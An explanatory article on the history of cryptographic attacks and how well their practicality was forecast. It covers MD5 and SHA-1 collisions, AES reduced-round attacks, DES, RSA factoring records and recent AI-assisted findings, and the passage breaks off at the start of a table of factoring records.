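# How attacks in computer security have grown, and how well anyone can forecast which will become practical

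## What it means for an attack to become practical

"Attacks always get better; they never get worse" is a common saying in computer security. In *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1* (February 18, 2005), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier reported it as an old saying inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes. Researchers had just found a shortcut against SHA-1, then the most popular hash function (a function that condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint). That August, in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, he wrote that he had heard the saying came from inside the NSA, so the attribution is hearsay. He called it the cryptographer's adage in *Another New AES Attack*, about the standard cipher AES. In *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis* (2013), he made the narrower claim that cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes, always gets better.

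Schneier used the saying in 2005 to argue for replacing a weakened algorithm early. It can easily be read as a forecast too, that every attack that works in theory today will soon work against real targets. Replacing a weakened algorithm early can be good advice even if that forecast is wrong.

### The part that needs no evidence

For a system that does not change, such as a published cipher with a fixed key length, C(t) is the smallest number of computing steps required by any attack published by time t. New papers add attacks, and published attacks remain known, so C(t) can fall or stay level but cannot rise. For such a system, "never get worse" means only this, and it would also be true of a cipher that nobody ever broke.

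Even this much assumes that the attacks on the list are correct. If one turns out to be wrong, the apparent effort needed to break a system can go back up. According to the security company Keyfactor, a paper by Simon dated July 31, 2026 would, if correct, have undermined the security of several new encryption standards against an attacker with a quantum computer. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry refuted it on August 15.

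The logic also doesn't determine how quickly attacks improve. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, includes a history of attacks on lattice cryptography, which is built on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Between 2008 and 2016, better versions of one method, sieving, reduced the computation needed to solve a reference problem by about 78 bits, or a factor of roughly 2^78. There were no further gains over the next nine years. Someone projecting the earlier average of 9.8 bits a year would have expected a further reduction of 88 bits.

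Schneier expected attacks to improve because other researchers read a result and build on it, and because computing gets cheaper. Both reasons are sound enough, but they concern a target that does not change. A stronger empirical claim is that *defended* systems become easier to attack over time. This could be false, because defenders fix flaws, lengthen keys and retire algorithms. Schneier did not make that claim. In the same 2005 piece he wrote that the electronic world was no less secure after the SHA-1 announcement than before. When Schneier (2011) repeated the saying about AES, he saw no reason to scrap the cipher and instead suggested more rounds of scrambling, with an increase from 10 to 16 for the 128-bit version.

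### Flaws, exploits and patches

Most attacks on working computers rely on a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a system that someone can use to break its security, and involve no mathematics of this kind. Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, described one in Microsoft Word 97 that Alex Gantman had reported. An attacker sends the victim a document with a particular code embedded in it. The victim edits the document and sends it back, unaware that Word has copied a file from the victim's disk into it. The attacker only needs to know the file's location on the disk.

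Word's handling of the embedded code was the vulnerability. The doctored document was the *exploit*, the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability. A *patch* is the vendor's correction to the software, and it protects a machine only after the owner installs it. Microsoft had stopped supporting Word 97 by then, so it could either write a patch anyway or tell its customers to upgrade. If a spy had used the trick before Microsoft knew of it, the flaw would have been a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that someone attacks before the vendor knows of it or has a fix.

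Data on such flaws often refers to two systems, CVE and CVSS. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that numbers each disclosed vulnerability, so that a vendor and a hospital can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, mostly by how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much control it would give. The basic severity score does not measure whether anyone will use the flaw in an attack, so a flaw can score 9.8 even if it harms no one because the program has no users.

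### From a result on paper to mass use

Schneier explained in the same 2002 newsletter that cryptographers use "attack" for anything that breaks an algorithm faster than brute force (trying every possibility), however impractical. Engineers use the word only for something that is practical, or at least possibly practical within a few years. *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005) defines a practical attack as one that an attacker could carry out in a meaningful amount of time for a meaningful amount of money. An attack that took trillions of dollars and decades of work for a single message would not qualify, but one that took a few thousand dollars and a few weeks might. Between those extremes, the answer depends on the attacker, since an intelligence service may easily afford an attack that a burglar could not.

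Whether an attack is practical depends as much on the access it requires as on the money. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported a new attack on a shortened form of AES. The attack is impractical because no victim will ever encrypt as many messages as it needs. According to Keyfactor, it covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and needs the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

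An attack that becomes dangerous may pass through five stages. It can begin as a *theoretical attack*, a method that beats the designers' security claim on paper but needs too many resources to carry out. An extreme recent example is a quantum algorithm that Anthropic shared in November 2026, which attacks certain lattice problems of the type that underlies current US encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel that reviews AI systems' cryptographic findings, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. For comparison, the observable universe holds something like 2^266 atoms. The result matters to theorists because enlarging these schemes in a certain way adds much less quantum security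 than they had believed. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, called the finding theoretical rather than practical.

The next stage is a *proof of concept*, a working demonstration, usually under favourable conditions. Writing the software tests the attack, and Schneier remarked in August 2005 that it uncovers both hidden problems and hidden improvements. But some attacks require too much computation to try. In 2002 Courtois and Pieprzyk proposed a technique that seemed, after others' refinements, to break AES in about 2^100 steps. Schneier doubted that anyone then alive would learn whether it worked, and he pointed out that people would discover the attack was real at the same moment they discovered they were at risk. Nobody has since produced a practical attack on the full cipher.

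Then someone has to turn the demonstration into a reliable tool. A demonstration can succeed just once, on a machine the researcher has set up, but a tool has to work on other people's machines, in configurations its author has never seen, preferably without crashing them and raising an alarm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of hazardous knowledge in language models, describes this stage, *weaponisation*, as often the hardest part of an attack. For a high-value target, finding the flaw and writing the exploit may take years. An attack counts as weaponised once it is reliable enough for real adversaries and they have started using it.

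The first users of an attack are often few and skilled, such as intelligence services and the more capable criminal groups. Mass use can follow when somebody adds the exploit to a framework such as Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits. *The WMDP Benchmark* notes that people with far less skill can then run it.

Many attacks skip a stage. Software flaws seldom have much of a theoretical phase, and skilled attackers may exploit a zero-day before anyone demonstrates it publicly. An attack can also stop at any stage for reasons that have little to do with how good it is. Another of Anthropic's 2026 attacks seriously weakened HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures. HAWK then left the standardisation process, so no one will forge HAWK signatures for profit. In early 2005 researchers built two digital certificates (files that vouch for a website's or person's identity) with the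 same fingerprint under the older hash function MD5. Both certificates named the same identity, however, and Hoffman and Schneier could think of no realistic gain for an attacker.

*Attack papers are case studies* (2018), a post on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, argues that a paper demonstrating an attack is good evidence that something is possible but poor evidence of how common it is.

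### Three meanings of "attack capability"

When people say that attackers are becoming more capable, they may mean that the best attack anyone knows has improved, that adversaries are using better attacks, or that attacks are doing more harm. Measuring each of these requires separate data.

Hoffman and Schneier's document shows how this choice can affect what people recommend. They agreed on every technical fact about the new attacks on hash functions but disagreed about what to do. Schneier looked at the best known attacks and wanted everyone to start moving to a stronger function at once, because those attacks would only improve. Hoffman looked at the harm so far and answered that nobody had shown any discernible real-world effect on current protocols. He also argued that it was unclear which replacement would last and that switching would itself cause confusion and incompatibility, but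 he said a practical attack would change his mind.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US federal bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption immediately. The two messages are compatible because the known attacks have improved but widespread damage has not followed. Two days earlier, *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026) had similarly distinguished a result that cryptographers would publish from one that breaks operational traffic.

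The best known attack can improve even as criminals use it less and do less harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10,000 firms run the same file-transfer program. In the first year, the best known attack is to trick an employee out of a password. Criminals do this to 400 firms and steal $40 million. In the second year, a researcher publishes an attack that needs no password and takes a minute. Within days the vendor issues a patch, which installs itself on nearly every server. The same update makes each login require a code from the employee's phone, so a stolen password is no longer enough. Criminals use the new attack on 30 firms that missed the update and steal $3 million. The saying holds for the old, unpatched version, since the best known attack on it has improved enormously. But use and harm have both dropped by more than nine tenths, so the firms' insurer would call it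 a good year, even though speakers at a security conference would call it a terrible one for the program.

In real data, too, losses can rise while other measures improve. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) sorted industry statistics into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Much of the data on threat and vulnerability had improved for defenders. The security firm Mandiant, for instance, found that the time organisations took to detect and eject intruders fell from over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. But the research firm Cyentia found that the median loss per incident had risen about fifteenfold since 2008. Healey and Jain acknowledge that much of this data has problems, and they rely on trends that appear in several sources.

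A single number can also fit opposite explanations. Google counted 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50 percent more than in 2022. Perhaps attackers had become more skilled, or perhaps defenders were patching old flaws so quickly that attackers had to use new ones, which Healey and Jain would count as a success.

### What makes a forecast testable

Many security predictions are too vague to be proven wrong. CIRG wrote that it was reasonable to expect improvements to the new lattice attack in the near future. That is sensible advice to cryptographers, but it doesn't specify when the improvements would come or how large they would be. In *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) inferred from the agency's guidance that someone had broken a common type of encryption. He wrote that "Something's going to drop," a prediction that almost any later news could confirm.

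A testable forecast has a date, a probability, and an outcome that a stranger could check. CIRG's expectation might become "There is a 10 percent chance that by December 31, 2027 someone will publish a quantum attack on ML-KEM-512 that needs fewer computing resources than the best one known on November 30, 2026." (ML-KEM-512 is the smallest version of one of the standards, and the 10 percent is made up.) The wording also makes clear that capability here means the best known attack, so the forecast could come true even if no adversary ever used the result.

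The usual way to grade such forecasts is the *Brier score*. Write the probability as a number p between 0 and 1, set o to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and take (p − o)². For a forecast of 80 percent:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's score is the average squared error over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, rather than a bolder or more cautious one.

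When events are rare, a Brier score means little without the score of a simple baseline beside it. Suppose that attackers exploit 2 of every 100 vulnerabilities. A forecaster who gives every vulnerability a 0 percent chance scores 0.02, which looks excellent but doesn't help anyone decide what to patch. Another forecaster gives 50 percent to four vulnerabilities, including both of the exploited ones, and 0 percent to the rest, which scores 0.01. The two scores are very close, but only the second forecast helps a defender decide where to look.

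## Hash functions and ciphers: which paper breaks became real

Cryptographers estimate how many computing steps an attack needs, so anyone can later compare the estimate with a working attack. Theoretical weaknesses in two widely used hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, led to working forgeries. Papers have described attacks on the cipher AES since 1998, but nobody has published a way to read the traffic it protects.

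### How a collision forges a signature

A SHA-1 fingerprint is 160 bits long. Signature software signs the fingerprint instead of the whole message, so a signature on one message is also valid for any other message with the same fingerprint. Two such messages form a *collision*. Collisions must exist because there are more possible messages than fingerprints. Signatures are safe only while nobody can find a collision.

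Brute force is likely to find a collision in a 160-bit hash after about 2^80 messages, because k messages form about k²/2 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 2^160 chance of matching. In the comments under his February 2005 post, Schneier described how a fraudster could use a collision. The fraudster writes many versions of "Buy 1000 shares" and of "Sell 1000 shares", varying only the invisible characters at the end, until a "buy" and a "sell" have the same hash. The victim signs one of them, and the fraudster attaches the signature to the other.

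This only works if the fraudster prepares both messages before the victim signs. Matching the fingerprint of a document that somebody else has already written is far harder and takes about 2^160 steps for SHA-1.

The mathematical shortcuts that beat brute force also give the attacker little control over what the colliding messages contain. A *chosen-prefix collision* removes most of that limit. The attacker picks two different openings, such as two people's names, then computes endings that make the fingerprints match. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Leurent and Peyrin demonstrated this against PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email and files. They made one key with the attacker's name and picture and another with the victim's name, whose identity certificates had the same fingerprint. Someone who checks the attacker's identity can sign the first certificate in good faith. The attacker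 then copies that signature to the second certificate and can sign documents as the victim.

### MD5: from a warning in 1993 to Flame

Ron Rivest published MD5 in 1992. A year later cryptographers found collisions in its compression function, the inner part that mixes in the message one block at a time. This did not give a collision in MD5 itself, and software companies deployed MD5 widely for over a decade. In 2004 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang found collisions in MD5 with a new mathematical method. A project called MD5CRK, which had been searching for one by brute force, then shut down (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, *The first collision for full SHA-1*, 2017).

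Chosen-prefix collisions followed in 2007. In 2008 researchers used one against a certification authority, a body that vouches for websites' identities. The computation took the equivalent of about 2^49 MD5 operations on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. It gave them a forged certificate that made them an authority too, so in principle they could impersonate any secure website. Timo Tervo, a commenter on Schneier's 2005 post, had already suggested getting an authority to sign a harmless request and then moving the signature to a certificate with much greater powers, though he wasn't sure it was possible.

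The forged certificate authority of 2008 was a proof of concept. In May 2012 researchers found Flame, espionage malware aimed at the Middle East. It used a forged signature to pose as Windows Update and infect Windows machines. Cryptographers worked backwards from the forgery and established that Flame's makers had used an unpublished chosen-prefix attack on MD5. Investigators have linked Flame to nation states.

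It took eleven years to get from the first weakness in MD5 to a collision, four more to reach a forged certificate authority, and another four before the public learned that spies were using the technique. Flame also shows that an intelligence service may already have an attack that needs less computation than the best published one. Published attacks kept improving too, and by 2017 an ordinary MD5 collision took about 2^16 operations, which a smartphone can manage.

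### SHA-1: twelve years from paper to collision

In 2005, Wang's team announced an attack on SHA-1 that needed about 2^69 operations, some 2,000 times fewer than brute force. Schneier compared this with the largest public computation of the time, in which 331,252 volunteers had spent 1,757 days searching for a 64-bit key. The SHA-1 attack required only about 32 times as much work as that search, so it was close to feasible from the start.

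Other researchers produced real collisions for versions of SHA-1 with fewer than its full 80 steps, reaching 64 steps in 2006, 70 in 2007, 73 in 2010 and 75 in 2011. In 2013 Marc Stevens published an attack on the full function that was estimated to take 2^61 operations. Two years later, *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, reported a collision in the compression function across all 80 steps, found in ten days on 64 graphics cards. A *freestart* collision lets the attacker change the function's fixed starting value, so it cannot be used by itself to forge anything, but the result let the researchers estimate the cost of a real collision much more accurately.

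An actual SHA-1 collision came in 2017, when researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, made two PDF files with different visible contents and the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The work took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-card time, equivalent to 2^63.1 SHA-1 operations. That is about one-sixtieth of the 2005 figure but four times the 2013 estimate. That estimate did not allow for the inefficiency of graphics cards at this task or of running a job across several data centres.

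Leurent and Peyrin's chosen-prefix collision took two months on 900 rented graphics cards. They paid $75,000, partly because they wasted some time on preparation, and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000.

### Walker's forecast, step by step

In October 2012 Schneier (2012), in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, published a cost forecast by Jesse Walker, a researcher at the chip maker Intel. It is unusually easy to check because Walker wrote down every step:

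- One SHA-1 operation takes about 2^14 processor cycles. The attack needs 2^60 operations (Stevens's figure in an early announcement), so it needs 2^74 cycles.
- A server has 4 processors with 8 cores each, and each core runs 2^31 cycles a second. That makes 2^36 cycles a second, or about 2^61 a year.
- The attack therefore needs 2^74 / 2^61 = 2^13, or 8,192, server-years.
- Amazon rents out a server for about $0.04 an hour, or $350 a year, which brings the total to about $2.77 million after rounding.

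Walker projected the cost for later years using Moore's law, which he took to mean that computing power doubles every 18 months. He assumed that servers would get faster while their rental price stayed fixed, so the cost of a collision would fall by three quarters every three years. He concluded that a crime syndicate could afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project by 2021.

The table sets his forecast beside later figures. The values for 2017 and 2020 come from applying his formula to those years.

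| Year | Walker's forecast | Later figure for an ordinary collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | – |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 (estimate) |
| 2017 | about $275,000 | $110,000 to $560,000 (graphics-card phase only) |
| 2018 | $173,000 | – |
| 2020 | about $69,000 | $11,000 (estimate) |
| 2021 | $43,000 | – |

Some of this accuracy was luck, because two errors partly offset each other. Ilya Albrekht, a commenter on the post, pointed out that a current Intel chip needed about 2^8 cycles for a SHA-1 operation, so Walker's cycle count was more than 50 times too high. Another commenter, Kevin Bowling, noted that Amazon's four-cent machine was far smaller than Walker's 32-core server, so the price was too low by perhaps a factor of ten. Correcting only the first error would cut the 2012 estimate to about $50,000, and correcting both would make it about $500,000.

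Walker's forecast for 2015 was six to nine times higher than the estimate that Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin made that autumn. Both calculations use essentially the same attack, so new mathematics explains little of the gap. The three researchers attributed it to graphics cards, which Walker had warned he was leaving out. According to the 2017 paper, one graphics card computed SHA-1 about 25 times faster than a whole ten-core processor, while using 2.5 times the power.

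But the 2015 estimate was probably too low. The 2017 team was lucky and needed about 2.5 times less work than expected, yet the graphics-card phase would still have cost $110,000 at Amazon's cheapest rates. With average luck it would have cost about $275,000, which happens to match Walker's formula for that year.

Better mathematics accounts for all of the error in Walker's forecast for 2020, whereas graphics cards account for most of the error in 2015. Leurent and Peyrin put the 2020 price of an ordinary collision at $11,000, about a sixth of what Walker's formula gives. Their improved attack had cut the work on the same model of card from 2^64.7 operations to 2^61.2, a factor of 11. With the old attack, renting the same cards would have cost roughly $125,000, nearly double Walker's figure.

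The hardware had fallen behind his schedule. Judging by the prices in the two papers, the cost of comparable graphics-card time only about halved between late 2015 and the end of 2019, while an 18-month doubling would have cut it to a seventh. The comparison is rough because one price is Amazon's and the other is from a company that rents out gaming cards.

*Hash snag*, a news report from January 2020, gives both Walker's $43,000 for 2021 and the $45,000 of 2020, but these are prices for different attacks. Walker was estimating the cost of an ordinary collision, while the $45,000 bought a chosen-prefix collision, which is more dangerous.

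Schneier wrote in a 2015 post, *SHA-1 Freestart Collision*, that faster computers are generally predictable, improvements to existing attacks are somewhat predictable, and new attacks are not predictable at all. SHA-1 suggests less confidence even about computer speed, since the price of the relevant computing at first fell much faster than Walker expected and then more slowly.

### What defenders did with the forecast

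Browser makers used Walker's numbers to set a deadline of January 2017 for dropping SHA-1 certificates, a year before he expected criminals to be able to afford a collision. In October 2015 the industry body for certificates was about to vote on allowing new SHA-1 certificates for another year, but the proposal's backers withdrew it after the new cost estimate appeared. Gervase Markham still quoted the old figures in a debate on that body's mailing list in December 2016. Abalea (2016), in *Posted on behalf of customer*, replied with the lower 2015 estimate.

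MIT Technology Review's *Faster Computation Will Damage the Internet's Integrity* (2012) predicted that SHA-1 would end "with a bang, not a whimper", after a sudden breakthrough. Instead, its use declined gradually, from about 28 percent of website certificates in September 2015 to about 1 percent by early 2020. Some danger remained, because Leurent and Peyrin still found SHA-1 in older versions of PGP software and in many programs other than browsers.

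No publicly known attack has used SHA-1 collisions the way Flame used MD5 collisions. In *Too Much Crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2019) listed the few cases in which codebreaking against a modern algorithm had compromised a real system. He named Flame for MD5, but wrote only that SHA-1 collisions "could have been exploited". Attacks on SHA-1 improved about as much as people had feared, but most of the valuable targets had stopped using it by the time an attack was affordable.

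### SHA-256 and the pessimists of 2005

SHA-256, which replaced SHA-1 in most uses, has a longer fingerprint and a more complicated design. At an October 2005 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, a panel discussed whether it would resist attack for ten years. Schneier (2005), in *NIST Hash Workshop Liveblogging (3)*, reported that some expected it to last that long and others thought it would fall in about five years. One person said ten years would be a world record for a hash function.

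The pessimists were wrong about SHA-256, though they had reasons for concern. Researchers had just broken MD5 and SHA-1 within a year of each other, and the new techniques were attracting more people to the field. Twenty-one years later, no one has published a collision attack on full SHA-256 that beats brute force. Aumasson calculated that the entire Bitcoin network, at its 2019 speed, would need about 2^38 years (some 275 billion) to find a collision by brute force.

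Attacks on SHA-256 have advanced further than optimists expected. Aumasson wrote in 2019 that cryptanalysts seemed to have given up looking for collision attacks on it. *Practical Collision on SHA-256* (Li, 2024) presented a collision for a version with 31 of the 64 steps. In 2026, one team published a theoretical attack on 37 steps, the first increase in the number of attacked steps in 12 years. Other teams brought an attack on 35 steps within practical reach and reduced the work for 36 steps to about 2^58 operations, less than Google's 2017 attack on SHA-1 took.

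SHA-256 is still in much better shape than SHA-1 was in 2006, eleven years before its full collision. By then researchers already had real collisions for 80 percent of SHA-1's steps, while the practical record for SHA-256 covers about 55 percent. That record jumped six steps after 12 years at a standstill, so there is no sensible rate to project, and each further step may be much harder than the last.

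### DES: a key that was too short

The cipher DES, the US standard from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try every key in under a day, and they estimated its cost at about $20 million.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a smaller machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. According to Schneier, it cost $250,000, and copies would have cost $50,000 to $75,000 each. If Diffie and Hellman's 1977 estimate had been right, and the price of computing had halved every 18 months, their faster machine would have cost about $1,200 by 1998. They had probably set the 1977 price much too low. But they identified the right weakness, and the people who called such a machine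 unrealistic helped keep DES in use for decades.

No mathematical trick was necessary. Aumasson points out that nobody has broken DES in practice by cryptanalysis, even after decades of work on it. Its designers could have prevented the attack with a longer key, and each additional bit would have doubled the attacker's work. (Factoring attacks on RSA, which do depend on better algorithms, have a separate record.)

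### AES: many papers, few rounds

AES replaced DES with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Researchers who cannot break all of its rounds (10 for the shortest key) try to break a version with fewer. Aumasson collected the results up to 2019, and the last entry for seven rounds brings them up to date:

| Version attacked | Earlier cost | Later cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 2^21.5 (2018) | 2^16.5 (2019) |
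| 6 rounds | 2^72 (1998) | 2^44 (2000) |
| 7 rounds, longer keys | 2^155 (2000) | 2^146 (2018) |
| 7 rounds, 128-bit key | 2^99 (2013) | 200 to 800 times faster (2026) |
| All 10 rounds, 128-bit key | 2^128 (brute force) | 2^126.2 (2011) |

Cryptographers had attacked seven rounds of AES by 2000, and seven is still the most they have attacked in the 128-bit version with a substantial saving over brute force. The 2011 attack on all ten rounds saves a factor of about 3.5 on paper, but the attacker first has to collect 2^88 encrypted blocks, and Aumasson judges that it would be less efficient in practice than brute force. The 2013 attack on seven rounds needs 2^100 bytes of storage, over 200 million times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016.

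Attacks on other modern designs are similar. ChaCha, a cipher that protects much web traffic, has 20 rounds. The best attack on it in 2008 covered seven rounds and required about 2^248 operations. By 2019 researchers had reduced that to about 2^235, still for seven rounds. For SHA-3, the newest standard hash function, researchers have computed collisions for 5 of its 24 rounds.

Aumasson quotes two predictions that Schneier made when the US government chose AES in 2000. Schneier believed that someone would find an academic attack on AES within five years, but that no one would ever find an attack that let them read AES traffic. No one found an academic attack on the full cipher in those five years. The second prediction has no end date, so it can never be confirmed, but it has held for 26 years.

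In a 2011 talk, *Cryptanalysis vs. Reality*, Aumasson gave several reasons why so many papers lead to so few practical breaks. Many attacks need an impossible amount of time or memory. Others break only one component, or assume that the victim encrypts data under several mathematically related secret keys, which sensible systems avoid. Attackers also have easier options, such as stealing a password or exploiting a software bug.

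He also warned that the ciphers in use are survivors, because cryptographers break weak designs before anyone deploys them. Researchers had demonstrated working attacks on 14 of the 56 published candidates for SHA-3 and come close with three more. AES's uneventful history is therefore little guide to how a new design will fare. A few weak ciphers still reach the public. One was A5/1, the cipher of the older GSM networks, and companies sold equipment for intercepting mobile phone calls that used it.

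In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson concluded from the slow progress of attacks that AES-128 would be just as safe with 9 rounds, ChaCha with 8 instead of 20, and SHA-3 with 10 instead of 24. All three would run faster. Schneier advised the opposite for AES-128, an increase to 16 rounds. The record since 2000 favours Aumasson, because attacks that need 2^99 or more steps have harmed nobody. The recent work on SHA-256 is a reason for some caution, since it followed a long standstill that he had taken as a sign that cryptanalysts had given up. An extra round makes a cipher or hash slightly slower every time it is used, but replacing a standard that turns out to be too weak can take a decade, as it did with SHA-1.

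### Attacks found with AI

The 2026 entry for seven rounds comes from Anthropic's work with its model Claude Mythos Preview. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) explains how the new attack builds on the one from 2013. Both are *meet-in-the-middle* attacks, which compute forwards from the original message and backwards from the encrypted one and look for a match. A large table, prepared in advance, describes the four rounds in the middle. To reach those rounds, the older attack had to guess several bytes. The new attack doesn't need to guess one of these bytes, for which the older attack tried all 256 values and rebuilt the data for the table lookup each time.

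This makes it 200 to 800 times faster, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The model did much of the work inside a system built by the researchers Nasr and Carlini, who then spent several hundred hours checking the claims and writing the paper. Constantin's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of each of the project's two discoveries at about $100,000.

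The other discovery, the weakness in the signature scheme HAWK, cut the work of recovering a secret key for HAWK's smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, which a single server could do in under four hours. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, notes that HAWK had come through two years of expert review. In line with Aumasson's point about survivors, AES has had more than 25 years of review, and the same model only improved an attack on it by a factor of a few hundred, leaving the attack still impossible to carry out.

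In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) saw no threat to AES in the result and thought it perhaps more significant that the model had found nothing stronger. That is useful evidence, but it comes from one model in one project. Human cryptographers also published an attack in 2026 that finds collisions in a hash function built from the full AES-256. The attack needs a quantum computer and does not recover keys.

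The lack of a better published attack may also be weaker evidence than it used to be that none exists. Birch notes that a list of 376 AI-written mathematics papers from OpenAI contained no cryptography, and he relays a report that AI companies have quietly begun testing whether their unreleased models can break important systems. If the companies find a serious weakness, they may warn the affected vendors long before publishing it.

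## Factoring: computing records and quantum estimates

RSA, the best-known method of public-key encryption, differs from AES in that a way to break it has been known from the start. An attacker needs only to factor one number that the key's owner publishes, so RSA's security depends on the size of that number. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the method in 1977. Forecasts of when factoring such numbers would become practical go back almost as far, and the dates given in many of them have now passed.

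### Why factoring breaks RSA

The owner of an RSA key picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product N along with a second number, e. To encrypt a message m, the sender computes m^e and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. The owner decrypts by raising that remainder to a secret power d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

With p = 3 and q = 11, N is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. If e is 3, then d is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4^3 = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The owner decrypts it by computing 31^7 and dividing by 33, which leaves 4 again. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out d in the same way, then read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature. Real keys today usually have an N of at least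 2,048 bits, or 617 digits.

### RSA-129 and the 40 quadrillion years

In August 1977 Martin Gardner described RSA in his *Scientific American* column and printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit modulus, now called RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. He assumed the best algorithm then known and a machine that needed only a nanosecond to multiply two 125-digit numbers and reduce the result.

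Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors of RSA-129 in April 1994. About 600 volunteers, coordinated over the internet, had run much of the computation on some 1,600 computers for about eight months. The factors were used to decrypt a message that read "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage."

Rivest mistakenly treated the algorithm as fixed. His figures imply about 10^33 multiplications. But the 1978 paper in which he, Shamir and Adleman set out RSA included a formula for the number of steps in a newer method by Richard Schroeppel. For 125 digits, the formula gives about 3 × 10^17 steps, which would take about eleven years at a nanosecond per step. The 1994 team used an even later method, the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981.

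The 1978 paper recommended using 200-digit numbers and estimated that factoring one would take 3.8 billion years at one microsecond per step. Researchers factored a 200-digit number in 2005.

### The number field sieve

Modern factoring methods look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. For N = 1649, 41² and 43² leave remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6400 = 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, the attacker computes the largest number that divides both 114 − 80 = 34 and 1649. That number is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

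For a large N, a *sieving* stage collects billions of relations among numbers that split into small primes. A *linear algebra* stage then finds a combination of them that gives squares. The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea of John Pollard's in 1988, keeps the numbers smaller than the quadratic sieve does, so that more of them split. Its running time grows roughly as

L(N) = exp[ 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ]

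where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. In words, the exponent grows a little faster than the cube root of the key's length. An extra bit on an AES key doubles the work of brute force, while an extra bit on a 1,024-bit RSA key adds less than 3 percent.

| Size of N | Exponent | Work compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 54.8 | 1 |
| 896 bits | 56.7 | about 7 |
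| 1,024 bits | 60.1 | about 200 |
| 2,048 bits | 81.0 | about 230 billion |

Factoring a 1,024-bit number therefore takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. The formula ignores lower-order terms and does not account for memory, so it is most reliable for comparing numbers of similar size. For the records of 2019 and 2020, it gives a ratio of 2.7, close to the threefold increase in computing time that the teams reported.

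Until November 2026 the formula rested on unproven assumptions about how often numbers split into small primes. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that Google's AI system Cogentic then proved that a factoring algorithm exists in the same broad speed class. The previous best proven result, from 1992, was in a much slower class. The proof gave attackers nothing new. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, explained in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) that it removes assumptions from a known method without making it faster.

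The article also named the proof as a likely source of a rumour that an AI company had broken RSA. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had repeated the rumour on November 25 without seeing the work. Two days later, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), he wrote that the breakthrough he specifically knew about posed no imminent danger to any system in use. If somebody has a better algorithm, the table above is obsolete, as Rivest's estimate was.

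### The records

Most of the numbers in the table come from public challenges set by the company RSA. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, warns that some are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, so RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-260. A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU-year is the same for a graphics processor. A MIPS-year, an older unit, is a year of running a machine that executes a million instructions a second.

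| Number | Bits | Date | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
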